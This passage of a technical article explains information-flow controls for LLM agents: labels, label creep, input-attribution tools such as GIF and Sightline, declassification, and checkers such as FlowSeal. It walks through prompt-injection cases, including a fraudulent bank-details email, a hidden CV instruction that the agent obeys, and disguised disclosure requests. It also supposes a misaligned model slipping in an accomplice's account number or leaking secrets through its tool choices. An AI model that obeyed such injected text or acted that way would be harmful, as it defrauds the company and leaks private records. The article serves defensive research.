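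GitHub's command-line coding agent has an experimental setting that uses these labels to enforce policies for selected GitHub tools. The setting does not yet support other servers. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for those servers, but someone must choose a policy for each tool and specify how its results are structured and labelled.

### If the operator distrusts the model

FIDES assumes a trustworthy model. If the company distrusts the model, joining the model's own label, U, to every reply makes every reply untrusted, whatever the agent has read. Compare two payments by the bookkeeping agent, based on notes from different runs of the assistant:

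| What the assistant had read | Payment's label if both models are trusted | Payment's label if the models are distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list only | T | U |
| False email | U | U |

The label separates the safe payment from the dangerous one only if the models are trusted. Otherwise both payments have the same label, so the policy must either refuse all payments or allow them all.

Leaving out the model's label would hide the risk of a misaligned model without removing it. LLMbda gives a reply the label of the conversation that produced it, and SPA gives any fixed value in a plan the label of the user's request. A misaligned model could write an accomplice's account number into a payment after reading only trusted data, and both systems would label the number as trusted. The payment would then pass a check for trusted arguments, even though Garby and colleagues note that a fully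 compromised model cannot bypass the checks on tools unless its program marks untrusted data as trusted. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude such alignment failures from what SPA defends against.

Confidentiality labels remain useful because they record which secrets the model has read, and the model can't remove them. A policy can use them to stop the model from copying payroll figures into an email. But explicit secrecy doesn't cover implicit flows, so a misaligned model could use its choice of tools to send a secret one bit at a time.

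The company has to rely on permissions and the flow graph to decide which of a distrusted model's actions need checking. The assistant has no permission to make payments, but it can reach eight other components, including payroll, which it reaches through the shared folder. The bookkeeping agent can reach only the payment tool.

Every path from either agent to the payment tool crosses the edge that carries the bookkeeping agent's 25 daily payment requests. That edge alone forms a cut, which is a set of edges or components that every path from a source to a sink must cross. An ordinary program placed there could compare each account number with the supplier list. It would read the list directly so that neither model could alter it.

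## Label creep and measuring which inputs a model used

Labels can distinguish a safe payment from a dangerous one only while some data still carries a trusted label. In a busy deployment, that may not last long because of label creep, the steady spread of restrictive labels until almost everything carries them.

Suppose the company trusts its models but not its inbox. The assistant starts each run with an empty history, then rereads its recent notes:

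| Time | Event | Label | Did an email shape the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Assistant reads the supplier list and writes note 1 | T | No |
| 09:00 | Assistant reads a newsletter and writes note 2 about it | U | Yes |
| 10:00 | Assistant rereads note 2, then copies an account number from the supplier list into note 3 | U | No |
| 11:00 | Bookkeeping agent reads note 3 and requests a payment | U | No |

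The software blocks the payment, although the account number came directly from the supplier list. Note 3 is untrusted because the software joins the labels of everything in the history, which included note 2. Any later run that reads note 2 or note 3 will write more untrusted notes. A join can only keep a label the same or make it more restrictive, so untrusted data stays untrusted unless it is explicitly relabeled.

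*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label creep "label explosion" and lists tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. In ordinary code, software can follow a value from one statement to the next, but nothing in the program around a model records which parts of the prompt affected the output.

The company could rearrange its agents so that fewer of them receive untrusted data. It could also try to measure which inputs a model used and drop the labels of the inputs it didn't use.

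### How far rearranging the agents helps

In November 2026, Gregory and colleagues published a study of how much the arrangement of agents affects label creep. They simulated tasks made up of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, without running a language model. Each tool call belongs to one agent, and the agents pass results along two-way links. Certain calls introduce a high-sensitivity label, and any agent that receives or forwards labelled material keeps the label from then on.

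Their measure of utility loss is the share of tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one:

utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls ÷ all tool calls

Suppose one agent makes all 20 calls in a task and the fifth is sensitive. Calls 5 to 20 all count, so the loss is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. If a second agent makes eight of the later calls and receives nothing from the first, the loss falls to 40%.

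Most of the experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. Gregory and colleagues compared a mesh, which links every agent to every other, with a ring, a hierarchy, a star that routes messages through a central agent, and five random layouts. As a baseline, they gave each task exactly the links it needed. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the mesh matched the baseline, while the star lost about 5 percentage points more, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3.

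Across the nine layouts, density (the share of possible links that exist) had a rank correlation of −0.96 with utility loss, so denser layouts almost always lost less utility. Direct links help because a labelled message then doesn't pass through agents that have no use for it.

The layouts in the study differ in how many agents a label reaches during a particular task. Static reach cannot show this difference because every layout is connected, so a search would find that each agent can reach all the others.

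Increasing the number of agents from five to 20 also reduced the loss, since each agent's history acts as a separate compartment. But it adds links to monitor, from 10 in a five-agent mesh to 190 in a 20-agent mesh. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random layout, in which each possible link exists with probability 0.3, can come close to the mesh with far fewer links. However, they kept drawing layouts until every agent was connected, and their final five-agent layout had seven of the 10 possible links.

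Concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents reduced the loss further. The company could apply this by having a separate agent write notes from the supplier list. That agent would have no access to the inbox or to any note based on an email, so its notes would keep the label T. A note that needs both an email and the supplier list would still be untrusted, however the company arranged its agents.

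Even the baseline layout lost utility in the simulation, so structure alone does not prevent label creep. The percentages don't predict how many tasks a real deployment would fail, because the measure counts every call under a high label as a loss, including calls that a policy would allow.

### Leaving inputs out

The join of all input labels accounts for every input that could have influenced an output, while a measurement tries to determine whether a given input did. If the company could establish that the newsletter did not affect note 3, it could label the note T and allow the payment. It would first have to divide the prompt into parts and label each one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests dividing it by message or by the website each passage came from.

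One approach is to remove inputs and check whether the model's output is still as useful. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe the method as finding the influential messages and then regenerating the response from those messages alone. In the company's case, the model would rewrite note 3 from the supplier list without note 2 in its prompt. If the new version were as useful as the old one, the software could keep it and label it T. In tests with an agent, the method improved in more than 85% of cases on a baseline that used introspection to predict the label.

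*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even the optimised search for a smaller set of inputs needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. The paper's own system instead screens the history in a single pass, then masks the parts it classifies as irrelevant so that their labels do not spread.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and picks out the parts that the next step depends on. The other is a small neural network trained on attention scores. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the usual design for a language model, draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each of the model's many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight. The score for input token i and output token o combines those weights with their effect on the model's prediction error,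 L:

score(i, o) ≈ Σ | weight × ∂L/∂weight |

The sum covers every head in every layer. It estimates how much harder token o would be to predict if token i were masked.

To test whether the scores track real dependence, the researchers labelled 3,424 pairs of a tool call and an earlier passage by whether the call depended on the passage. They scaled the scores so that the highest-scoring token in each history scored 1. For unrelated pairs, 74% to 86% of the scores were below 0.2, compared with 14% for related pairs when GPT-4o ran the agent and 44% when Claude did. The scores therefore help distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones, but a cut-off at 0.2 would discard a large share of Claude's real dependencies.

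On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and lost less than 2% of task utility under attack, partly because it asks the user to confirm doubtful calls.

Masking improves on dropping a label because the masked text isn't in the prompt when the model writes its answer. But the screener has to read that text to mask it. Suppose an email leads the screener to judge that an old supplier note is relevant and the current supplier list is not. The screener masks the email and the list, and the agent pays an outdated account. The email's label is gone, even though the email determined what the agent saw. This is another implicit flow. To close it, the screener's choice would have to carry the labels of everything the screener read.

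### Measuring sensitivity in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive an output is to each passage in a prompt. A model turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If someone added a small amount of random noise, U, to the embeddings of one passage, the next token, Y, could reveal something about that noise. The more it would reveal, the more information flows from the passage to the output. The mutual information I(U; Y) measures this flow and is 0 if the token reveals nothing about the noise.

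Computing it exactly for a large model is impractical. GIF therefore replaces the model with a Gaussian channel, a simple formula that multiplies U by a fixed matrix and adds independent noise. The matrix comes from the model's own derivatives, so that the channel responds to very small changes in the same way as the model. The information that the channel can carry has a closed form:

capacity = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

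Here τ is the variance of the added noise, and λᵢ is the sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to noise in direction i. A direction with τλᵢ = 3 contributes ½ × log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit, and a direction with no effect contributes 0 bits.

Štorek and colleagues prove in Lean that

I(U; Y) ≤ capacity + o(τ),

where o(τ) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches 0. In practice, the software uses a cheaper approximation based on the sum of the λᵢ, which it estimates by sending a few random test vectors through the model.

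Their main example is an agent that screens job applicants. Its trusted instructions require five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV also contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys. GIF attributes the following flow into its recommendation:

| Part of the prompt | Estimated flow |
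|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the CV | 82 bits |
| Trusted hiring criteria | 27 bits |
| Remaining neutral text | 16 bits |

A label join would show only that the recommendation depends on the CV, as it must for any applicant. GIF also shows that the recommendation was about three times as sensitive to the hidden instruction as to the hiring criteria. GIF measures local sensitivity in bits, so a value of 82 bits does not mean that the recommendation contains 82 bits of text from the CV.

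Štorek and colleagues compared methods by how they ranked passages, because raw scores from different methods are not comparable. They tested whether injected text ranked higher in runs where an attack succeeded than in runs where it failed. On AgentDojo, with six models and the top five tokens from each ranking, GIF placed a successful attack above a failed one 75% of the time, compared with 56% for their version of RTBAS's attention method and 50% for guessing. With the top 50 tokens, GIF's figure was 91% and the attention method's was 84%.

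The ranking can also reduce how much a reviewer has to read. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, a judging model used 63% to 73% fewer tokens when the researchers gave it only the most influential passage for each action instead of the full record. Across all their tests, judges that read the top one to three passages scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as judges that read everything.

Štorek and colleagues go further and argue that GIF can certify that a passage had no effect. In their example, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the neighbour's address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, while the model's last-layer attention gives it 9%. To justify dropping a confidentiality label, a zero has to mean that no information got through, so a useful ranking is not enough.

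### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, examine an agent's records after it has finished. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Explicit content propagation:** material from the source appears in a later tool call, perhaps in different words. In one example, an agent rewrites a confidential patient note and includes it in a research memo.
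- **Implicit control influence:** the source changes which tool the agent calls or whether it calls one, but none of the source's content appears in the call. For instance, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its results to an outside server instead of running code locally.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the influence passes through stored memory into a later session, as the false bank details did between Monday and Friday.

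NeuroTaint stores labels with saved items so it can link a later action to its original source. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint first looks for traces of the source in the call. It checks for a unique marker it added to the source text, then for shared wording, and finally for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in smaller chunks.

If NeuroTaint finds no trace, it uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with a neutral result, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a judge model to assess whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the verdict is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

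This test prompts the judge to predict the agent's behaviour, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again. The judge also supplies its own confidence score, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability. The test neutralises one source at a time, so it could miss the influence of two emails that request the same payment, because the agent might still pay if either remained.

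On TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 187 of 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. The comparison system, FIDES, found 108 and raised 106. NeuroTaint looks far better on these results, but there are reasons for caution.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench themselves, around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint detects. FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks, which test whether an agent's behaviour was unsafe. FIDES decides whether to allow a call before it runs, so it is meant to be cautious about a path that might carry an attack, whereas NeuroTaint audits a completed record and so cannot stop a payment.

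The version of FIDES in the test may also have been weaker than the original design. Costa and colleagues describe a label join that marks any call the model makes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, so the system should miss few flows within a session. But FIDES missed 92 flows in the test, including 40 on four frameworks where it reported nothing. This suggests a problem with how the test connected FIDES to those frameworks.

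The scenario labels are also a problem because they record whether a flow should occur, not whether it did. When the researchers replaced the agent's small model with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model blocked some attacks before they reached a tool, which would have left no flow to find.

### Learning which inputs the output used

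The tool in *Sightline* (November 2026) examines a recorded call to a language model and classifies each input in the prompt as used or unused in the output. It combines attention with a statistical limit on errors. An input counts as used if the output repeats or transforms its content, or if that content determined a decision, a value or the format.

The researchers tested it on prompts from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, where a family is a repository and its copies. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs went unused. Most of the taint that a label join adds in a single call therefore comes from inputs the model used, and even a perfect measurement would remove at most about one label in seven.

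An agent's long history may contain more irrelevant material than a prompt written for one purpose. Some labels could also be removed after the model has answered. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) traced inputs through both the model and the surrounding code to a sensitive operation, and found that only 110 of 353 input-operation pairs were connected. Its sample was different, but the result suggests that ordinary code analysis can show that many inputs the model used do not reach a sensitive operation.

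Sightline relies on the fact that attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between token positions. If no later position attends to an input, a very small change to that input cannot affect the output. The researchers proved this in Lean. This fact alone rarely shows whether a model used an input, because models attend at least slightly to everything and may attend closely to text they never use. Sightline therefore records how much each attention head attends to each input, and a trained classifier converts these measurements into a score.

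To choose a cut-off, it uses a method called conformal calibration:

1. Collect calls from many repository families, with labels that show which inputs the outputs used.
2. Draw one used input at random from each family and compute its score.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate, α. With n families, let k be α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Set the cut-off at the kth-lowest score, and drop the label of any input that scores below it.

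With 1,000 families and α = 1%, k is 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. If a new call comes from the same population as the calibration calls, the chance that a used input scores below the cut-off is at most 10 in 1,001.

At this setting, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the spurious ones, depending on the model. The best competing method removed between 22.4% and 37.7%. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs were unused, so Sightline removed roughly 5% to 9% of all the labels a join would have added.

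The gain can be greater for agents, because dropping one label also prevents later steps from inheriting it. In recorded AgentDojo runs, with a looser miss limit of 5%, Sightline removed half of the labels that came from unused inputs. It let through none of 34 attack calls, but that test used the same recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the method. A sample of 34 is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

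Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It needs access to a model's attention, which is usually unavailable for commercial models, so the researchers tested whether one model could be used to analyse another's calls. Among the four open models they tried, this reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but they did not test it on calls to a commercial model. Two weaknesses of the evaluation are that a language model reconstructed the input values from source code and that three other models supplied the labels used as correct answers. As a check that did not depend on those labels, the researchers planted unique values in prompts and collected 476 outputs that repeated them word for word. Sightline detected the flow in all 476.

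### Confident answers and duplicated text

*Sightline* also explains why other measurements can show no influence when an input decided the output. Methods based on derivatives, including GIF, can fail this way when the model is confident. Suppose a model chooses between "approve", with a score of 20u, and "reject", with a score of 0, where u is 1 if the invoice matches an order and −1 if it does not. When u = 1, the model approves with a probability of more than 99.9999%. The gradient of that probability with respect to u is only 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, even though changing u to −1 reverses the decision.

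Such confidence is common. Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in one output in five. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the stronger version of GIF ranked a used input above an unused one 62.5% to 75.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for Sightline. A zero from GIF therefore shows that the output is insensitive to small changes at that point, but doesn't certify that the input had no effect.

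Methods that remove one input at a time can handle confident answers, since deleting the order record would change the decision. They fail when the prompt contains the same information twice. If the false account number appears in both an email and the assistant's note about it, deleting either one leaves the number in the prompt and the payment unchanged, so the test finds that neither affected the payment. Agents that reread their own notes routinely create this kind of duplication.

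On the same kind of ranking, the accuracy of one-at-a-time removal fell from at least 92.9% to between 54.0% and 68.8% when the researchers added two extra copies of a value to a prompt. Sightline stayed at 99.0% or above. The two failures follow from how the methods work, but the exact margins are less certain because the Sightline team implemented all the competing methods itself, and some were designed for other purposes.

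Low attention to an input does not prove that the model didn't use it, either. *Sightline* gives an artificial example in which attention to an input is about two parts in a billion, yet changing the input would reverse the output. The input's content determines how much attention it receives, so a different value would have received more. No used input in the Qwen3-8B data received so little attention, but that sample does not rule such cases out.

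### Why these guarantees are weaker than noninterference

Noninterference covers every possible input, while GIF's theorem covers only infinitesimal changes to one prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the effect an attacker could have by replacing a whole email.

Sightline's guarantee holds on average, and it assumes that new calls are statistically interchangeable with the calibration calls. Attackers break this assumption by choosing their wording. An email written to score below the cut-off could lose its label every time, even if the miss rate on ordinary emails stayed at 1%.

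An average miss rate can also understate the rate on the outputs that matter most. In one analysis of Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* set the overall miss rate at 5%, but the rate was 10.1% on the most confident fifth of outputs. That group is likely to include short decisions such as "approve". Calibrating each fifth separately kept all of them within the chosen limit but removed fewer spurious labels.

Like small leaks, small miss rates add up over many calls. Suppose an attacker's text influences 50 calls, each with a 1% chance of a miss, and the misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss is

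1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent, since calls that use the same prompt template tend to fail together. This correlation makes a run with no misses more likely, but it also lets one weakness expose many calls at once. It doesn't change the expected number of misses. If all 1,000 of the company's daily emails influenced something the assistant wrote, a 1% miss rate would wrongly remove about ten labels a day.

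Each lost label can have lasting effects. If the software wrongly labels a note as trusted, that label will apply every time the bookkeeping agent opens the note, and a payment based on the note will pass the integrity check.

Measuring inputs also cannot rule out bad behavior by a model that the company distrusts. The model could make up a false account number, and every email could still correctly score zero.

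## Declassification and endorsement

Measuring inputs can remove labels from data that an untrusted source did not affect. But sometimes the source did affect the data and the operator still wants the action to go ahead. When a supplier changes banks, the company has to get the new account number from outside, usually in an email. Noninterference would require the company to make the same payments whatever that email contained, so it could never pay the supplier at its new bank.

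Confidentiality has the same problem. A payment reveals its amount to the payee, and a login page that rejects a password reveals that the guess was wrong. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) points out that noninterference is too restrictive for most real systems, so most information-flow tools include ways to relax a label. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label, for example from H to L, and endorsement relaxes an integrity label, for example from U to T. Once a system allows either, noninterference no longer holds.

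### Why exceptions deserve attention

Programmers who use these tools tend to assume that most security faults will lie in the exceptions, which they can then audit by hand. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, turn this assumption into a theorem. They compare two attackers. The real attacker can read public data and change untrusted data while a program p runs. The ideal attacker can affect the program only through its exceptions. The theorem states that for every real attacker there is an ideal attacker such that

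behaviour(p, real attacker) ≈ behaviour(p, ideal attacker),

where behaviour includes both what the program does and what the attacker learns. To see how one attacker can stand in for another, suppose the real attacker can read a variable that always holds 42. An attacker with no access to the variable could simply write down 42, so the access gives nothing away. If the variable held a password, no such imitation would work.

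Kanniwadi and Myers prove the theorem for programs in a small language that pass an automatic check of their labels, and they verified the proof by computer. An AI agent is not such a program, but if the software around it labels every flow correctly, the same reasoning suggests that reviewers should concentrate on the places where that software relaxes a label. The company's reviewers would then concentrate on the 25 daily payment requests rather than the 1,000 emails.

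### Four questions about an exception

In 2009 Sabelfeld and Sands organised research on declassification around four questions: what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. The same questions work for endorsement. The edge from the bookkeeping agent to the payment tool needs both kinds of exception, because each payment tells the payee something and because text from outside the company helps to decide it. The company might answer as follows:

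| Question | Declassification: what the payee learns | Endorsement: what outside text may decide |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The amount, the date and a purchase-order number | Which invoice to pay, but not the account number |
| Who? | The finance director sets the rule | An employee confirms any new bank details |
| Where? | In a checking program just before the payment tool | In the same program |
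| When? | When a payment goes out | After the invoice falls due, and once per invoice |

A rule can fail if it leaves out one kind of limit. Suppose the company lets the agent pay any invoice under £5,000 without a check. This limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so an attacker could send 40 invoices for £4,900 each and collect £196,000. Intransitive noninterference limits only where influence can pass, by confining it to a named gate.

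A policy can set different requirements for each part of a payment. In banking tests of LLMbda, a label-tracking agent language, Garby and colleagues required a trusted recipient for an ordinary payment. The amount, subject and date could come from an untrusted source, provided the recipient was allowed to read them. Requiring a trusted recipient keeps money out of an attacker's account, but an untrusted email could still inflate a payment to a genuine supplier.

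### Robust declassification

A release rule is dangerous if an attacker can influence it. Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to prevent this. It requires that an attacker be unable to affect what a system releases or whether it releases anything.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent writes a short reference on each payment, which the payee can read. The company allows this so that the agent can quote a purchase-order number. The agent's notes also contain a confidential price from a rival supplier. A supplier emails to ask that future payment references include the best price on file, and the assistant copies the request into a note. The bookkeeping agent then follows it. The supplier sees one of these references:

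| Email the supplier sent | Rival's price is £90 | Rival's price is £95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | PO-118 | PO-118 |
| Request for the best price | 90 | 95 |

The supplier learns the rival's exact price with the request, but learns nothing about it with an ordinary invoice. Robust declassification forbids this difference. As Cecchetti and colleagues explain, if an attacker cannot learn a secret with one attack, no other attack may reveal it. Checking this property requires four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks, whereas checking ordinary noninterference requires two.

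Programming languages enforce the property by allowing declassification only at trusted points in a program. In the example, an untrusted note determined what went into the reference, so the software would refuse to release the reference. An ordinary program could instead fill in the purchase-order number from the company's own records. Costa and colleagues describe FIDES's trusted-action policy, used without the reader policy, as a form of robust declassification.

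If the company distrusts its models, an ordinary program or a person has to make every decision to declassify.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Endorsement needs a corresponding restriction. Suppose the company agrees on a secret passphrase with each supplier and stores it in the supplier list. When new bank details arrive, a program compares the passphrase in the assistant's note with the stored one. If they match, the program endorses the new account number.

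An attacker who doesn't know the passphrase emails false bank details and writes that the passphrase is "the one you have on file". The assistant looks up the passphrase and adds it to the note. The passphrases match, so the company pays the attacker.

Ordinary label rules allow the assistant to copy the secret passphrase into the note, because the note then becomes secret too. The program's mistake is to endorse the note as if the sender had supplied everything in it. Cecchetti and colleagues found the same flaw in a password checker that accepts a secret guess. Faulty or malicious code can submit the stored password as the guess, which lets someone log in without knowing the password.

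Their remedy is transparent endorsement, which forbids a system from endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. Together with robust declassification, it gives a property called nonmalleable information flow. In the simple scheme with four labels, where an attacker can read L and write U, the two rules have this effect:

| Label | Can the system declassify it? | Can the system endorse it? |
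|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | Already public | Already trusted |
| (T, H) | Yes | Already trusted |
| (U, L) | Already public | Yes |
| (U, H) | No | No |

The same limits apply to the decision to make an exception, so untrusted data must not trigger a declassification, and secret data must not trigger an endorsement.

The note with the copied passphrase is labeled (U, H), so the program is not allowed to endorse it. The company can fix the check by reading the passphrase directly from the supplier's email, which is labeled (U, L).

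The term "nonmalleable" comes from cryptography. An encryption scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one encrypted value into a related one without reading either. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction with the same weakness. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" and win by the smallest possible margin. Alice's number can flow into Bob's bid because both bids carry a label so restrictive that neither bidder can read them. The auction is safer if Bob's bid carries a less restrictive label that lets him read it, because the software then blocks that flow.

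Kanniwadi and Myers define nonmalleable information flow in a way that does not depend on how the program marks its exceptions. A program satisfies the definition if an attacker who can change untrusted data as a function of secrets has no more power than one who cannot.

Neither rule ensures that an exception is sensible, so someone still has to decide whether to allow it. For example, a program that published every supplier's prices each Monday would satisfy robust declassification, because no attacker could influence the release.

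### Typed outputs and capacity

Another way to limit an exception is to restrict the form of the data that passes through it. In FIDES, the planning model can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, choose from a fixed list, or write free text. Software enforces the format by allowing the quarantined model to generate only tokens that fit it. FIDES then adds the type of answer to the label. The types form their own ordering, according to how much information each can carry:

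yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer about an untrusted public email has the label ((U, L), yes/no). A policy can accept this label for a consequential action and reject ((U, L), free text). Costa and colleagues reason that a yes or no is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. They left enforced output formats out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need them, so FIDES's AgentDojo results do not show how well these formats work.

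Quantitative information flow measures how much an output can carry. An output with n possible values has a capacity of at most log₂ n bits, and k such outputs have a capacity of at most k × log₂ n bits:

| Output | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice from four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Thirty yes-or-no answers | About 1.07 billion | 30 bits |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ | About 3,300 bits |

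For confidentiality, an output's capacity limits how much it can help someone guess a secret. Seeing one of n possible answers can multiply the chance of a correct first guess by at most n. If the secret is a random four-digit code, a yes-or-no answer can raise that chance from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2 in 10,000.

The limit weakens when an attacker can collect many answers. Thirty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item in a billion. If the company's software asked one such question about each of its 1,000 daily emails, the answers could carry 1,000 bits a day, enough for a message of 125 characters at eight bits each. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers must therefore also limit how many it accepts.

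The capacity of an answer does not measure the harm it can cause. The answer to "Should we pay this £40,000 invoice?" carries one bit, while a choice between four ticket queues carries two and matters much less. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a workflow asks whether a draft is approved for external release, and a one-word answer can determine whether confidential data leaves the organisation. They argue that restricting the format of an answer does not give its source the authority to make the decision, so the system also has to check who may approve a release.

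A small output can also lead to a larger one. In the calendar example from Costa and colleagues, a one-bit answer determines whether the agent creates an event. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts all the event's details (date, time and participants) from the email, and the agent passes them to the calendar tool.

For payments, the company can restrict the options as well as the format. A UK sort code and account number together have 14 digits, which gives a capacity of about 46.5 bits. If the quarantined model instead chooses from a list of 60 approved suppliers, the capacity falls to about 5.9 bits. Most of the protection comes from the company having already approved every account on the list. An attacker could still make the company pay the wrong supplier, but could not add a new account.

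### Explicit endorsement in LLMbda

LLMbda makes each endorsement a visible step in the program. The expression "endorse target value" returns the same value with a new label:

context ⊔ (integrity of the target, confidentiality of the value)

Here the context is the label of the decisions that led to this point in the program. The formula prevents an endorsement from revealing a secret. If a program endorses a (U, H) value in a trusted, public context, the result is (T, H), which is still secret. The formula also prevents untrusted code from endorsing its own data. If an untrusted email determined whether the program reached this step, the context is untrusted and so is the result.

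Garby and colleagues prove that confidentiality survives any number of endorsements, a result they call insulated noninterference. An observer who sees all public data, trusted and untrusted, can learn about secrets only from whether the program finishes. This holds whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and however the program endorses them. The proof works for any way of dividing labels into two independent parts, so swapping confidentiality and integrity gives a version in which integrity survives declassification.

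The theorem puts no limit on damage to the part of the label that the program relaxes, so a program can endorse an attacker's account number and pay it without violating the theorem. The basic construct doesn't enforce transparent endorsement either, so the company's program could use it to endorse the note with the copied passphrase.

Endorsements can also build on one another. Suppose a program endorses an email too early and then has a model write code based on it. The code runs in a trusted context, so its own endorsements take full effect. Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that blocks such chains by permanently marking each value it endorses and stopping the program if a value already has the mark. The parser also rejects generated code that uses the basic endorsement construct directly.

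A second wrapper endorses only values from a fixed list:

1. Make an endorsed copy of the value.
2. Check whether the copy is in the list.
3. If it is, return the endorsed copy. Otherwise, return the original value, which is still untrusted.

The order matters because checking the untrusted original first would make the context untrusted, so the endorsement would have no effect. With n options on the list, each endorsement should let through at most log₂ n bits of an attacker's choice, though Garby and colleagues have not yet proved this bound. Both wrappers leave the rules of the language unchanged, so the existing theorems still apply.

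The fixed list works well for ticket categories but not for the banking tasks in AgentDojo, where the agent has to endorse account numbers and amounts it finds in files. Both successful attacks on Randori, the agent built in LLMbda, used such an endorsement. Garby and colleagues justify these endorsements on the grounds that a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. The endorsement records that choice, and a reviewer can check whether the user made it because the planning model writes the endorsement before reading the file.

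This justification depends on trusting the planning model, because the basic construct doesn't stop the model from endorsing more than the user intended. If the company distrusted the model, it would have to write the endorsement rules itself and give the model access only to restricted wrappers.

### A model that decides what to release

Lists and fixed formats don't work for ordinary messages, which can reveal a secret in countless ways. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which has a language model judge each release. FlowSeal protects a personal agent that holds someone's private records and receives requests from other people.

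FlowSeal's software intercepts every tool call that would write or share something. It allows the call if the destination is on a trusted list and refuses it if the destination is on a blocked list. For any other destination, a separate model called the content checker receives the outgoing text and the protected records that the recipient may not see. It does not receive the agent's conversation. It returns "safe" only if it judges that the text neither reveals nor derives from any of those records.

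Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against three new attacks that make a disclosure look like ordinary work. For comparison, they used a defence consisting only of instructions that told the agent to obtain consent when someone requested information. The table shows the average share of sensitive items that leaked over 105 scenarios, each run three times:

| Attack | Instructions only | FlowSeal |
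|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete false entries from a list, leaving the true ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask for a one-word reply by email, but for the details on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The instructions often failed because the agent didn't recognise these tasks as requests for information. FlowSeal's interceptor runs whether or not the agent recognises them as such.

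To measure what the checker contributes, the researchers replaced it with a fixed answer and repeated the shared-document attack:

| Content checker | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Without exceptions, the agent could not complete any harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and the records' owners ignored requests for consent. The leak rate was slightly higher when the checker blocked everything than when the model decided, so differences of about one percentage point are probably noise, either in the runs or in the scoring model's judgements.

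FlowSeal did worse when sharing was the right outcome. In a version of the test where owners gave consent if asked, the agent under FlowSeal asked for consent less often than under the other defences tested, and it shared the requested records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6%.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly returns "safe". The theorem does not establish how often this error occurs, especially when someone is trying to cause it. The researchers report that the checker can miss paraphrased secrets and suggest that an attacker might split a secret across several harmless-looking messages. FlowSeal can also miss a secret that nobody registered as a protected record.

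An attacker can influence the checker itself by shaping the text it reads. This happened to another defence, PrivacyChecker, in a small test on live Gmail and Notion accounts. An attacker's page described disclosing a diagnosis as treatment coordination, and the model judging the release accepted that description. The attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items under PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal.

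Hiding the conversation from FlowSeal's checker removes much of this influence, but an attacker can still ask the agent to include particular wording in its message, which could contain instructions to the checker. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their tests, so their results do not show how the checker would respond.

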